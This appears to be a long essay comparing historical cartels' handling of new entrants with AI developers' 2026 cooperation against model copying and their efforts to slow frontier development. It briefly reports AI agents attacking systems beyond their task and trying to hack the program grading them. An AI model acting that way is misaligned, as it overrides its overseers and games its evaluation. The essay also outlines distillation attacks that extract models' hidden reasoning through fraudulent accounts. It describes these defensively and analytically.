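Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as game theory would predict for a self-interested player, defecting in the dilemmas and cooperating when that served its interest. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus did better in the dilemmas, where each had a reason to defect, than in the assurance games, where each needed only to trust the other side. In the assurance games, the 15 models failed 43% of the time to reach the outcome both sides preferred. Cobben and colleagues then changed the games to make cooperation easier, which improved outcomes by up to 31%, with mediation helping the most.

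## The record of other industries: how cartels met new entrants

The history of cartels can show how real industries treat newcomers, which experiments with students playing for small sums cannot. A cartel is a group of firms that explicitly agree to fix prices, limit output or divide a market. Courts, officials and historians later obtained some cartels' letters and contracts, so economists know more about how cartels worked than about rivals who coordinated without an explicit agreement. Cartel members could talk to and pay one another, and firms without those advantages would probably find a newcomer harder to handle.

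### Why cartels ended

*What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) surveys decades of research on cartels. In most large samples, the average cartel lasted between about four and ten years, but many collapsed within a year and others survived for decades. The paper also compares detailed studies of 50 cartels in 19 industries. The table shows what ended these cartels.

| Main cause of breakdown | Share of the 50 cartels |
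|---|---|
| Entry | Just over a third |
| Failure to agree on terms | About a quarter |
| World wars | 15% |
| Legal action | Just over 10% |
| Secret cheating | Less than 10% |

The percentages do not add up to 100, because some cartels were still operating and some studies gave no cause for the breakup. Newcomers may have caused more trouble than the table shows. If a cartel invited a newcomer to join and then could not agree on the newcomer's share, Levenstein and Suslow counted this as a failure to agree on terms.

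Larger samples give a less clear picture. Entry accounts for 16% of breakdowns in a sample of 71 international cartels from the 1920s and 1930s, and entry and substitute products together account for 41% in another. Cheating and disagreement account for 24% to 59%, but these samples do not separate secret price cuts from open disputes. In the case studies that do, disputes over terms were much more common. This supports Fearon's view that bargaining can be as big an obstacle as enforcement.

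The two main threats to a cartel are disputes among its members and competition from outsiders. As a cartel ages, its members often get better at settling disputes, but outsiders have more time to respond to high prices.

### How members kept each other in line

Successful cartels mostly avoided price wars, although in the simplest theory the fear of a price war keeps firms from cheating. American sugar refiners took accusations of cheating to their trade association, where the accused firm could defend itself. When a refiner did break the rules, the others usually ignored it or matched its move. In the cartel for bromine, a chemical then used in medicines, a firm that broke the international agreement usually paid compensation.

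Levenstein (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, found that more recent international cartels were less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand shifted, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since a failing cartel has more cheating to punish. But the result gives little support to the idea that regular price wars help a cartel last.

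The threat of retaliation still mattered in the bromine industry. The American company Dow had agreed to leave certain regions to German producers. When the First World War stopped German exports, the Germans could no longer punish Dow, and it began selling in those regions at once.

Distrustful rivals have also used an intermediary to start colluding. Hao (2026), in *Equilibrium Transition and Cartel Formation*, studied three pharmacy chains with about 92% of sales in Chile. After a price war in 2007, they made 42 failed attempts in about a month to raise the price of a medicine together. They succeeded once drug companies began passing proposed prices and dates between them. One chain raised its price first, and the others followed over the next few days. The chains quickly repeated this to restore their normal margins, but were slower to raise margins further because the first to move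 still risked losing customers. Outsiders posed little threat, since most of the country's roughly 600 independent pharmacies did not stock branded prescription medicines.

### Cartels that left no record

All of these figures come from known cartels. Prosecutors chose some of the samples, and historians tend to choose industries with good records and long or eventful histories. *Swimming in Dark Water* (Imhof, Madies and Huber, 2026) cites estimates that authorities have a 10% to 20% chance each year of detecting and convicting a given cartel. At those rates, between 33% and 59% of cartels that lasted five years would escape. The ones that escape may be better organized, or may need less of the communication that leaves evidence.

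Levenstein and Suslow suggest that industries with very few firms may not need an explicit cartel at all. If so, the best examples of restraint are missing from the record. The record may also omit industries where firms never formed a cartel because entry was easy and they expected newcomers to ruin it. It therefore probably understates how often the prospect of entry prevents coordination.

### British shipping: fighting the weak and admitting the strong

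From the 1870s, British shipping lines formed cartels called conferences, which set cargo rates and sailing schedules on a route. The conferences were legal, so their members wrote openly about their plans. In *Entry and Predation*, Scott Morton (1996) collected 47 cases between 1879 and 1929 in which a new line entered a route run by one of three conferences, which served South Africa, India and the Far East.

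| Conference's response | Newcomer admitted | Newcomer left | Outcome unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price war (14 cases) | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| No price war (33 cases) | 28 | 4 | 1 |

A typical price war lasted about three months and halved rates to the ports the newcomer served. In 1891, the rate to Calcutta fell from 258 pence to 90 during a price war with the India Mutual line, which then left. In the four cases where a newcomer left without a price war, it and the cartel agreed to stay out of each other's territory.

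The conferences mostly fought weak newcomers. Eight of the 14 price wars were against lines less than five years old, although such lines made up under a third of the entrants. Conferences eventually admitted 32 established lines but only four young ones. Allowing for other differences, Scott Morton estimated that being young raised a line's chance of facing a price war by about 36 percentage points. Large lines and lines that arrived when trade on the route was growing were less likely to face one. Growing trade made a price war more costly and made it easier to give a newcomer some sailings without taking them from existing members.

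This pattern suggests that the conferences fought when they expected to outlast the newcomer. Scott Morton found little sign that they fought to maintain a reputation, because a price war was no more likely when a long time had passed since the last one. But 47 cases are too few to rule out a modest effect.

Cartels considered social status as well as money. Podolny and Scott Morton (1999), in *Social Status, Entry and Predation*, found that shipping conferences were 40% less likely to attack a newcomer whose owner had high social status. Members may have found it easier to trust people from their own circle, or preferred their company.

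State backing could also help a newcomer. The Japanese government subsidized the shipping line Nippon Yusen Kaisha and instructed it to keep export rates low. The Far Eastern conference fought the line in 1896, cutting the Yokohama rate from 480 pence to 300, but the line won full entry in stages by 1901. Across all 47 cases, however, subsidized lines were neither more nor less likely to face a price war.

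The conferences also made customers reluctant to switch. A merchant who shipped only with conference members for six months earned a rebate, usually 10%, but received it only after staying loyal for another six to nine months. Trying a new line could therefore cost a merchant 10% of a year's freight bill.

Members did not always agree on whom to fight. In July 1903, the lines serving Bombay planned very low rates in the Persian Gulf trade, aimed at "specially punishing" a newcomer, the Strick Line. By August, some wanted to give Strick a monthly sailing to Bombay if it left the Gulf. The head of the Clan Line objected that this would benefit the Gulf lines but hurt those trading between Bombay and Liverpool. Conferences often settled such conflicts with payments between members, which reduced the free-rider problem that theory predicts. Cartels in vitamins, steel, nitrogen and explosives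 likewise divided the cost of excluding outsiders by market share.

The shipping conferences admitted 36 of the 47 newcomers. They may still have deterred other lines, but nobody can count those that considered entering and decided against it.

### American railroads: new lines and price wars

The Joint Executive Committee was a legal cartel of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It set official rates and gave each company a share of the traffic. *A Study of Cartel Stability* (Porter, 1983) uses weekly prices and quantities to work out when the railroads were cooperating and when they were in a price war. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) compares Porter's estimates with press reports from the time and gives the dates when new lines opened.

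| Year | Weeks of cooperation, press reports | Weeks of cooperation, Porter's estimate | Changes in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | Grand Trunk opens a new line in July |
| 1881 | 15 | 26 | |
| 1882 | 48 | 41 | |
| 1883 | 47 | 52 | New York Central opens a new line in March; Chicago and Atlantic enters in June |
| 1884 | 22 | 33 | |
| 1885 | 12 | 26 | |
| 1886 (16 weeks) | 7 | 16 | Chicago and Atlantic leaves in March |

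Cooperation weakened in the year after each of the two groups of entrants arrived, but two episodes are too few to show that entry was the cause. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, found some support for Green and Porter's theory that weak demand can trigger a price war. Mariuzzo and Walsh also trace the wars to surprises in the grain market, and neither study found that an unusual market share for one railroad triggered them.

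Other studies give newcomers a larger role. *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* (Lobato and Walsh, 1994) found that unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new firms both helped to explain rate cuts during the winter, when ice kept competing ships off the Great Lakes. *Entry Effects on Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Vasconcelos, 2004) added entry to Green and Porter's model. In the extended model, cooperation is less stable if entry is cheap and the incumbents admit newcomers, and the railroad data supported these predictions. The demand and entry explanations are compatible, since a cartel that must share its profits with a newcomer has less to lose from a price war when demand drops.

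The railroad cartel coped better with competition it could foresee. Ships returned to the Great Lakes every spring, and Mariuzzo and Walsh found that the cartel adjusted its prices to this cycle without collapsing.

Debt may also have contributed to the railroad cartel's breakdowns, since a firm that urgently needs cash to pay its lenders has, in effect, a low discount factor. *The JEC Revisited* compares the heavily indebted railroads with the parcel companies of the same period, which were all creditors and whose cartel had no breakdowns.

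At least one railroad president was sure that competition was more dangerous than cheating by cartel members. *A Critique of Cartel Theory* (Ulen, 1979) quotes John Murray Forbes of the Chicago, Burlington & Quincy: "We can stand a good deal of cheating better than competition."

### Swiss road builders: control of the asphalt

Between January 1999 and March 2005, road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino rigged the bids for virtually every contract. They had a written agreement of 13 articles and met every week to choose who would win each contract. The other members then submitted higher bids. Imhof and colleagues estimate that the cartel raised prices by at least 45%.

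The cartel's power over outsiders came from its control of asphalt. Builders must lay asphalt within about an hour and a half, before it cools, so a mixing plant can serve only customers within 50 to 80 kilometers. Twelve of the canton's 17 road builders controlled 60% to 80% of the supply through two jointly owned plants. The agreement barred members from selling asphalt to outsiders, so a newcomer would have had to build its own expensive plant before it could compete.

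The same rule kept members loyal, because a firm that broke the agreement risked losing its asphalt and therefore its business. Members did not need to pay each other, partly because they usually gave each contract to a firm that was nearby or short of work. Those firms probably had the lowest costs, so the bids looked competitive enough to pass standard statistical tests for collusion.

Control of asphalt was one barrier to entry in Ticino, but mountains and political borders also isolated the canton, demand was predictable, and the industry had almost no innovation. The case therefore shows that control of an input can protect a cartel under favorable conditions, but not how well it would work elsewhere.

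### Nitrate: a way around the scarce input

A newcomer can defeat control of an input by finding a way to do without it. Levenstein and Suslow report a study of 54 international cartels, which found that technological change was decisive in ending four of them: rubber, zinc, sulphur and nitrate.

Nitrate was an ingredient of fertilizers and explosives. Most of the world's supply came from natural deposits in Chile, and a rival without a similar deposit could not mine its own. Then German chemists learned to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and a factory began doing so on an industrial scale in 1913. Manufacturers could turn ammonia into nitrate, so any country with enough energy and engineering skill could produce its own. Owning the deposits no longer let producers keep prices high by limiting output.

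Control of an input can encourage outsiders to invent substitutes, because they face high prices and fear being cut off. Cartels may also be slow to respond to these inventions. Levenstein and Suslow cite an argument that established firms in a cartel are less likely than newcomers to adopt innovations, which leaves profitable openings for outsiders.

Disruptive technological change does not always end coordination permanently. The bromine industry also went through such change and gained new entrants, but its cartel repeatedly re-formed. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein found that the cartel's success depended on many of the conditions that theory emphasizes, including what firms knew about and expected of each other.

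### Did control of inputs work better than threats?

The cases suggest that it did, though they differ in too many ways for a clean comparison.

| Cartel | Main obstacle to newcomers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American salt producers, 19th century | Few lasting obstacles | Each arrangement collapsed within a year or two |
| American railroads, 1880s | Cost of building a line | New lines opened, and cooperation was intermittent |
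| British shipping | Price wars and loyalty rebates | Conferences admitted 36 of 47 newcomers |
| Ticino road builders | Control of asphalt | Little outside competition for six years |
| Nitrate producers | Natural deposits | A new technology made the deposits less valuable |

The diamond industry provides some further support. Mines are scarce, and the cartel led by De Beers lasted a hundred years before its first breakdown. It took in newcomers without disruption, and the largest firm's share fell only from nearly 100% in 1880 to 80% in 1994.

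A threat works only if the newcomer believes it and cannot afford to test it. Rich or well-connected shipping lines could, and most of them got in. Control of an input works against rich newcomers too, unless they can buy or build their own supply. But this comparison may overstate the advantage of input control, because the shipping data include only lines that entered, while the effect of the asphalt ban was that nobody tried.

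### Chips compared with asphalt

AI developers also depend on a scarce input, the advanced chips that provide computing power. The road builders could withhold asphalt because they owned the plants, but most AI developers buy or rent chips from suppliers that would gain by serving newcomers too. To keep chips from newcomers, developers would therefore need the suppliers' cooperation or a government's help. American export controls are the closest equivalent, but they do not stop an American start-up with enough money from getting chips.

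Computing power is also harder to confine than asphalt. A developer can rent it from a data center on another continent, and chips remain useful for years, so a newcomer can stockpile them before anyone restricts sales. As with nitrate, a country that fears being cut off has a reason to develop its own supply.

The more important difference is that AI developers' knowledge spreads to their rivals. A new AI company can save computing power by distilling a stronger model, hiring an incumbent's researchers or reading published work, whereas a rival road builder could not save asphalt by studying the cartel's roads. Controlling the supply of chips does not let incumbents take back knowledge that has already spread.

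Scarce chips should therefore make it harder to enter the frontier than the market just behind it. A company that wants to build the most capable model needs a great deal of computing power, however much it has copied. A company that sells slightly older capabilities at a low price needs much less for training, though it still needs chips to serve its customers. Open-weight publishers can avoid that expense by letting users run the models themselves.

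A threat to cut off computing power would work on only some of the incumbents. Google designs its own chips and runs its own data centers, so its rivals could not easily punish it this way. A developer that rents computing power from a competitor is more vulnerable, much like a Ticino road builder.

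## The AI industry: joint action against copying and cheap open models

AI developers can try to hold newcomers back by stopping them from copying the latest models. By early 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were helping each other detect copying, even though they compete hard for customers. This is the clearest case so far of rival AI developers acting together against newcomers. The companies coordinate explicitly, by talking to each other, but the public knows little about what they exchange.

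### How copying lowers the cost of catching up

In distillation, a developer sends many questions and tasks to a strong "teacher" model and trains its own "student" model to produce similar answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, distinguishes this practice from "adversarial" distillation, in which outsiders copy a model without permission, often through covert access.

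The most valuable material is the teacher's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. From these steps, the student learns how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, says reasoning is among the most expensive capabilities to develop, so copying it is a tempting shortcut. Developers therefore hide most of their models' reasoning, and copiers try to extract it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one company that tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful ones on a larger scale.

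A copier still needs computing power and many outputs from the model it copies. Anthropic found in its own experiments that distillation, which trains a model on such outputs, significantly improved coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the copiers had collected.

### DeepSeek's R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. R1 came within about three points of the best American model on an index of more than 50 benchmarks, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (pieces of words), while OpenAI charged $60 for o1, a model of similar ability.

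A week after R1's release, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17% in a day, cutting its value by almost $600 billion. Investors feared that AI developers would need fewer of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet listed on the stock market, so they had no public share price to show how much investors thought R1 would hurt them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to R1 by saying that the company would "pull up some releases". On January 31, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model that cost $4.40 per million output tokens, and let people try it for free in ChatGPT. But Altman had said before R1 came out that o3-mini was about two weeks away, so R1 was probably not the main reason for the release date.

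OpenAI and its partner Microsoft soon investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly taken large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to build R1. In September 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026), US security agencies alleged that DeepSeek had run an organized distillation campaign since late 2024 to produce training data for R1. If so, R1's cost was low partly because DeepSeek drew on research that American companies had paid for.

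### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all complained publicly about copying. OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was still extracting outputs from American models. Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) made the most detailed accusation, attributing 16 million exchanges and about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

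Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers went through resellers that disguise where requests come from. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place.

Anthropic's September figures were much higher.

| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
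|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | None | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | None | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure | |

At its July rate, DeepSeek made as many exchanges with Claude in about four hours as Anthropic had attributed to it in the whole February report. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. The totals also include more than training data. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned its answers as if their own models had written them. Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges for training.

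Moonshot faced two further accusations. In July, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said it had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of copying (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). According to Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?*, OpenAI had seen about 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users on July 24 and 25 that used one technique for exposing hidden reasoning. It later found similar requests from over 15,000 users, and had shut down the whole campaign by July 28.

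OpenAI could not tell whether all these users belonged to one group. Infobae's *OpenAI acusa a Moonshot AI de lanzar más de 10.000 ataques* (2026) reports that OpenAI linked only a core of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The dates also weaken any link to Kimi K3. The campaign began on July 1 and peaked more than a week after Moonshot released K3 on July 16, so most of what it collected could only have helped a later model.

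### Theft, ordinary learning or a security risk

Google calls unauthorized distillation theft of intellectual property. In Formosa Deportiva's *From Silicon Valley to DC, the tech world is suddenly obsessed*, Pukar Hamal, founder of a security company, compared the practice to copying the homework of a student who went to all the lectures.

Other American companies worry more about the remedies. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 others published a letter that called distillation a widely used technique and urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They suggested that targeted legal and commercial measures could deal with unlawful extraction, and they did not defend fraudulent accounts. They also had commercial reasons for their position. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and in August Meta released its own open-weight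 model, Muse Glimmer, which it had trained partly by distillation.

Critics also accuse OpenAI of hypocrisy, because it trained its models on vast amounts of material from the internet and still faces copyright lawsuits. OpenAI argues that training on public material can be fair use. Playtech's *OpenAI, supărat că altcineva i-a „copiat tema* points out that OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot is different, because it concerns thousands of accounts used together to break a service's terms. Breaking those terms would be a breach of contract, which is not the same as theft. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither American nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. Some of the resellers' methods, such as paying with stolen credit cards, would be illegal whether or not distillation is.

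The security argument against copying is that copies don't inherit the original's safeguards. Anthropic found that a distilled model can help people acquire dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even if the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. It also warned that GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rivaled its own Claude Mythos at hacking. But any powerful open-weight model with weak safeguards poses this danger, whether or not its developer copied anything. Distillation adds to the risk mainly by making such models available sooner.

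Anthropic has also restricted help to competitors more generally. In June, in a document quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, it announced hidden safeguards that would make Fable 5 less effective for developing competing models. It expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic. A rule against helping competitors protects Anthropic's revenue even when a competitor has good safeguards, so it is harder to justify on safety grounds than a rule against unsafe copies.

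The accused companies have said little in public beyond some general denials. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded when TechInformed reported the February accusations, and Moonshot had not responded to OpenAI's accusations when The Register covered them. The Chinese government warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, 2026, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*).

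Sources also disagree about how much the copying helped. On September 8, three US agencies published an advisory that called distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development strategy, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). SCSP is more cautious, recognizing genuine Chinese engineering advances and noting that benchmark scores alone cannot separate them from the effects of copying.

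### What the rivals share

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using it to share information about attempts to copy their models, with the aim of detecting copying, identifying who was responsible and blocking it. Hindustan Times republished the story as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it took part. Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, although Anthropic had written in February that it was sharing technical indicators with other developers.

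Sharing is useful because a copier can spread its requests over many accounts and several companies, so each company sees only part of the pattern. Stigler's price-cutter could likewise take much less business unnoticed if its rivals pooled what they knew. Anthropic says that in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms, which helped it identify who was behind the February campaigns.

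Sharing details of suspicious accounts is a relatively easy form of cooperation, because a company loses little by doing it and benefits if its rivals do the same. Turning away paying customers is more expensive, and each company has to do that for itself. Anthropic has given up significant revenue by blocking copiers, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

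People familiar with the effort told Bloomberg that it was also limited because the companies were unsure how much antitrust rules allowed them to share. The government has since encouraged cooperation. In June, a presidential memorandum told agencies to form partnerships with companies against distillation, and the September advisory recommended that organizations share intelligence. But Microsoft, one of the Forum's founders, signed the July letter against broad restrictions, so the founders do not agree on everything.

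Outsiders cannot tell how often the companies exchange information, how detailed it is, or whether a warning from one leads another to ban an account. They also could not easily tell if the talks turned to prices or release dates. Google's recent price cut and rapid releases suggest that the companies have not generally agreed to stop competing. The case is good evidence that rivals who distrust each other can cooperate against a common threat when they give up little by doing so. It is much weaker evidence that sharing information keeps new entrants out, because the companies could have made their largest known improvements in defense on their own.

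### Copiers turn to Gemini

One such improvement came in October, when Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data copiers collected by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic had made it harder to move Claude's hidden reasoning between accounts and had built a system to block attempts to extract it. It also banned persistent offenders, capped their usage or charged them for blocked requests. The blocking system wrongly flags less than 0.1% of what it checks, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

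Anthropic can count only the copying it detects, and some copiers no longer need to query Claude themselves. The Chinese company SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect such conversations.

OpenAI strengthened its defenses too. On December 3, The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that many Chinese developers were turning to Google's latest models. According to a summary of the report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao, *美媒：中国企业转向蒸馏Gemini模型 谷歌将加强防堵*, Google had noticed an abnormal surge in demand that looked like distillation, and was banning suspicious accounts and preparing further defenses.

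This is what one would expect if deterrence is a weakest-link problem, in which the group is only as well protected as its least protected model. Another possible explanation is that Google had just released strong new models, since copiers also switch when there is something better to copy. In the campaign that Anthropic described in February, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

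Zhipu's conduct is better evidence because its reason for switching models is known. Zhipu first tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills but gave up when Anthropic's safeguards hindered the effort. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees then moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American developer's best model, expressly because they judged their safeguards to be weaker.

The simple weakest-link model still exaggerates the problem because it ignores how good the least protected AI system is. If the only system that is easy to copy is six months behind the best, the other companies' defenses still delay the copier. Those defenses achieve much less when the easily copied system is Gemini 4, which is close to the best. Even so, Lianhe Zaobao reported that the American companies' defenses, together with tighter chip controls, had already disrupted some Chinese release plans.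 It is unclear how much each contributed.

The model also assumes that an incumbent loses the same amount whichever company's model the newcomer copies. But a company that copiers target directly has to deal with fraudulent accounts and may lose what makes its model distinctive. When Anthropic and OpenAI drove copiers towards Gemini, they gave Google more reason to protect its model, without needing any promise from Google. If Google succeeds, copiers may turn to cloud companies that resell the same models, which is one reason Anthropic wants those companies to join the effort.

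### Entry that the defenses did not stop

Chinese open-weight developers stayed close to the frontier throughout this period. On the index that SCSP uses, the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from about three points in January 2025 to about nine that November. In a later comparison, Fable 5 scored 163, five points above Kimi K3's 158. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still only about three months behind in December. The gap might have been wider or narrower without the defenses, and the latest figures came too soon after the October crackdown to show its full effect.

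Other newcomers came from outside China. In late October, the French company Mistral published the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, according to The Next Web's *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon followed with Ergo, even though it is a major investor in Anthropic. Blocking fraudulent accounts does not stop a company with enough money and computing power from training its own model.

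Ergo also shows how a weaker model can take business from a stronger one. It passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test, against 85% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). At these rates, a customer that can tell which tasks failed could try Ergo first and send only the failures to Opus 5.5. Compared with using Opus 5.5 for everything, it would pay 10% of the cost for Ergo and 35% for Opus 5.5, saving 55%, and Anthropic would lose 65% of the work.

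Some American companies benefit directly from the Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reported in July that prominent American developers were building products on them. These companies can use open-weight models without fraudulent accounts. Restrictions on Chinese models would raise these companies' costs, so they have little reason to support the frontier developers' campaign. Better defenses against copying could weaken future Chinese models, but would not take away the ones these companies already use.

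## The AI industry: the attempt to slow down together in 2026

An AI developer gives up far more by slowing down than by sharing details of suspicious accounts, because a developer that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier. During 2026, the heads of the leading American developers first said they would slow down if their rivals did, then proposed limits for the whole industry. In early December they were still arguing about how to measure such a limit.

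### Promises that depend on rivals

The idea of jointly limiting the pace of AI development is several years old. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that the leading developers could agree to cap the annual growth of frontier capability, with a new international organization backing the agreement.

The promises in companies' own safety policies were weaker, and some depended on what rivals did. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its safety requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and would still keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Such a clause works as a mild trigger strategy, because one careless release can lead a second company to loosen its rules, and a third can then cite both to justify loosening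 its own.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each said that they would slow down if others did. Anthropic had previously promised to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its rivals did. In February it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Such a promise requires nothing of a developer until its condition is met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recalls an Anthropic pledge to slow down only if every rival did the same, and objects that Anthropic would never have to keep it because one rival would always refuse. The remarks at Davos still gave rivals some of the reassurance that an assurance game requires. But a developer that preferred racing could safely say the same thing if it expected another developer to refuse.

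In a July 28 open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

On September 12, Amodei (2026) took up the letter's phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and progress had been much faster since about the summer. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the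 entire internet.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk now that researchers had stronger models to study.

The essay proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its commitments. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law made this difficult. Democratic governments would also seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for its rivals. Doing so reduces a developer's secrecy but does little to slow its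 work. The limits on progress would slow that work, and they still depended on what others did.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the replies to the essay came within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote an hour after it appeared that "Dario is right". Altman agreed early in the afternoon, and Hassabis wrote in the evening that the direction was correct but the details needed working through. Musk's support was the least expected because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown.

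These statements were public, so each leader also knew that the others had seen them. In an assurance game, that should make restraint easier to start. But the leaders had not agreed on what "slow" meant, and Berkowitz doubted that they would. Musk soon gave it a narrow meaning. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports him saying that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would delay products while the race continued inside the companies, where rivals cannot see it.

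David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the campaign was a bid for regulatory capture. Sacks ignored what a company would lose by slowing down alone, but his dare was a fair test of the steps that a company could take by itself.

### Talks and the White House accord

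Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told a briefing in Washington that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had already been working together on safety for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). He compared this to aviation, where competitors have cooperated on safety for decades. Anthropic had proposed a limited waiver of competition law for such cooperation, but Lehane thought the three companies could do without one.

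Business Today also relayed a report by The Information that the companies were working on an industry standards body. Altman had reportedly told employees that the companies would have to create it without relying on the US government to lead. The companies' later publications give little sign that such a body existed, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the talks. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on November 22, urges developers to establish shared norms but mentions no organization for doing so.

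What the companies did sign was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it on September 29. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It sets out four layers of oversight, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains:

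- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

The accord names no common auditor or standard testing method. According to AI Central, the 308-word accord includes no deadlines or penalties, and Trump called it "morally binding". AI Central also argues that the accord calls for less than the companies had publicly demanded, since frontier developers already had safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight.

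None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a signatory could comply in full while speeding up. The promise to meet regularly and establish standards may be the most useful part for coordination. In the pricing experiments, groups of four coordinated far better when they could hold non-binding talks than when they couldn't communicate, and the benefit lasted after the talks ended. The accord gives six companies a recognized occasion to talk, though one of them sells chips to the others and has little to gain from a slowdown.

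### How far the companies opened their doors

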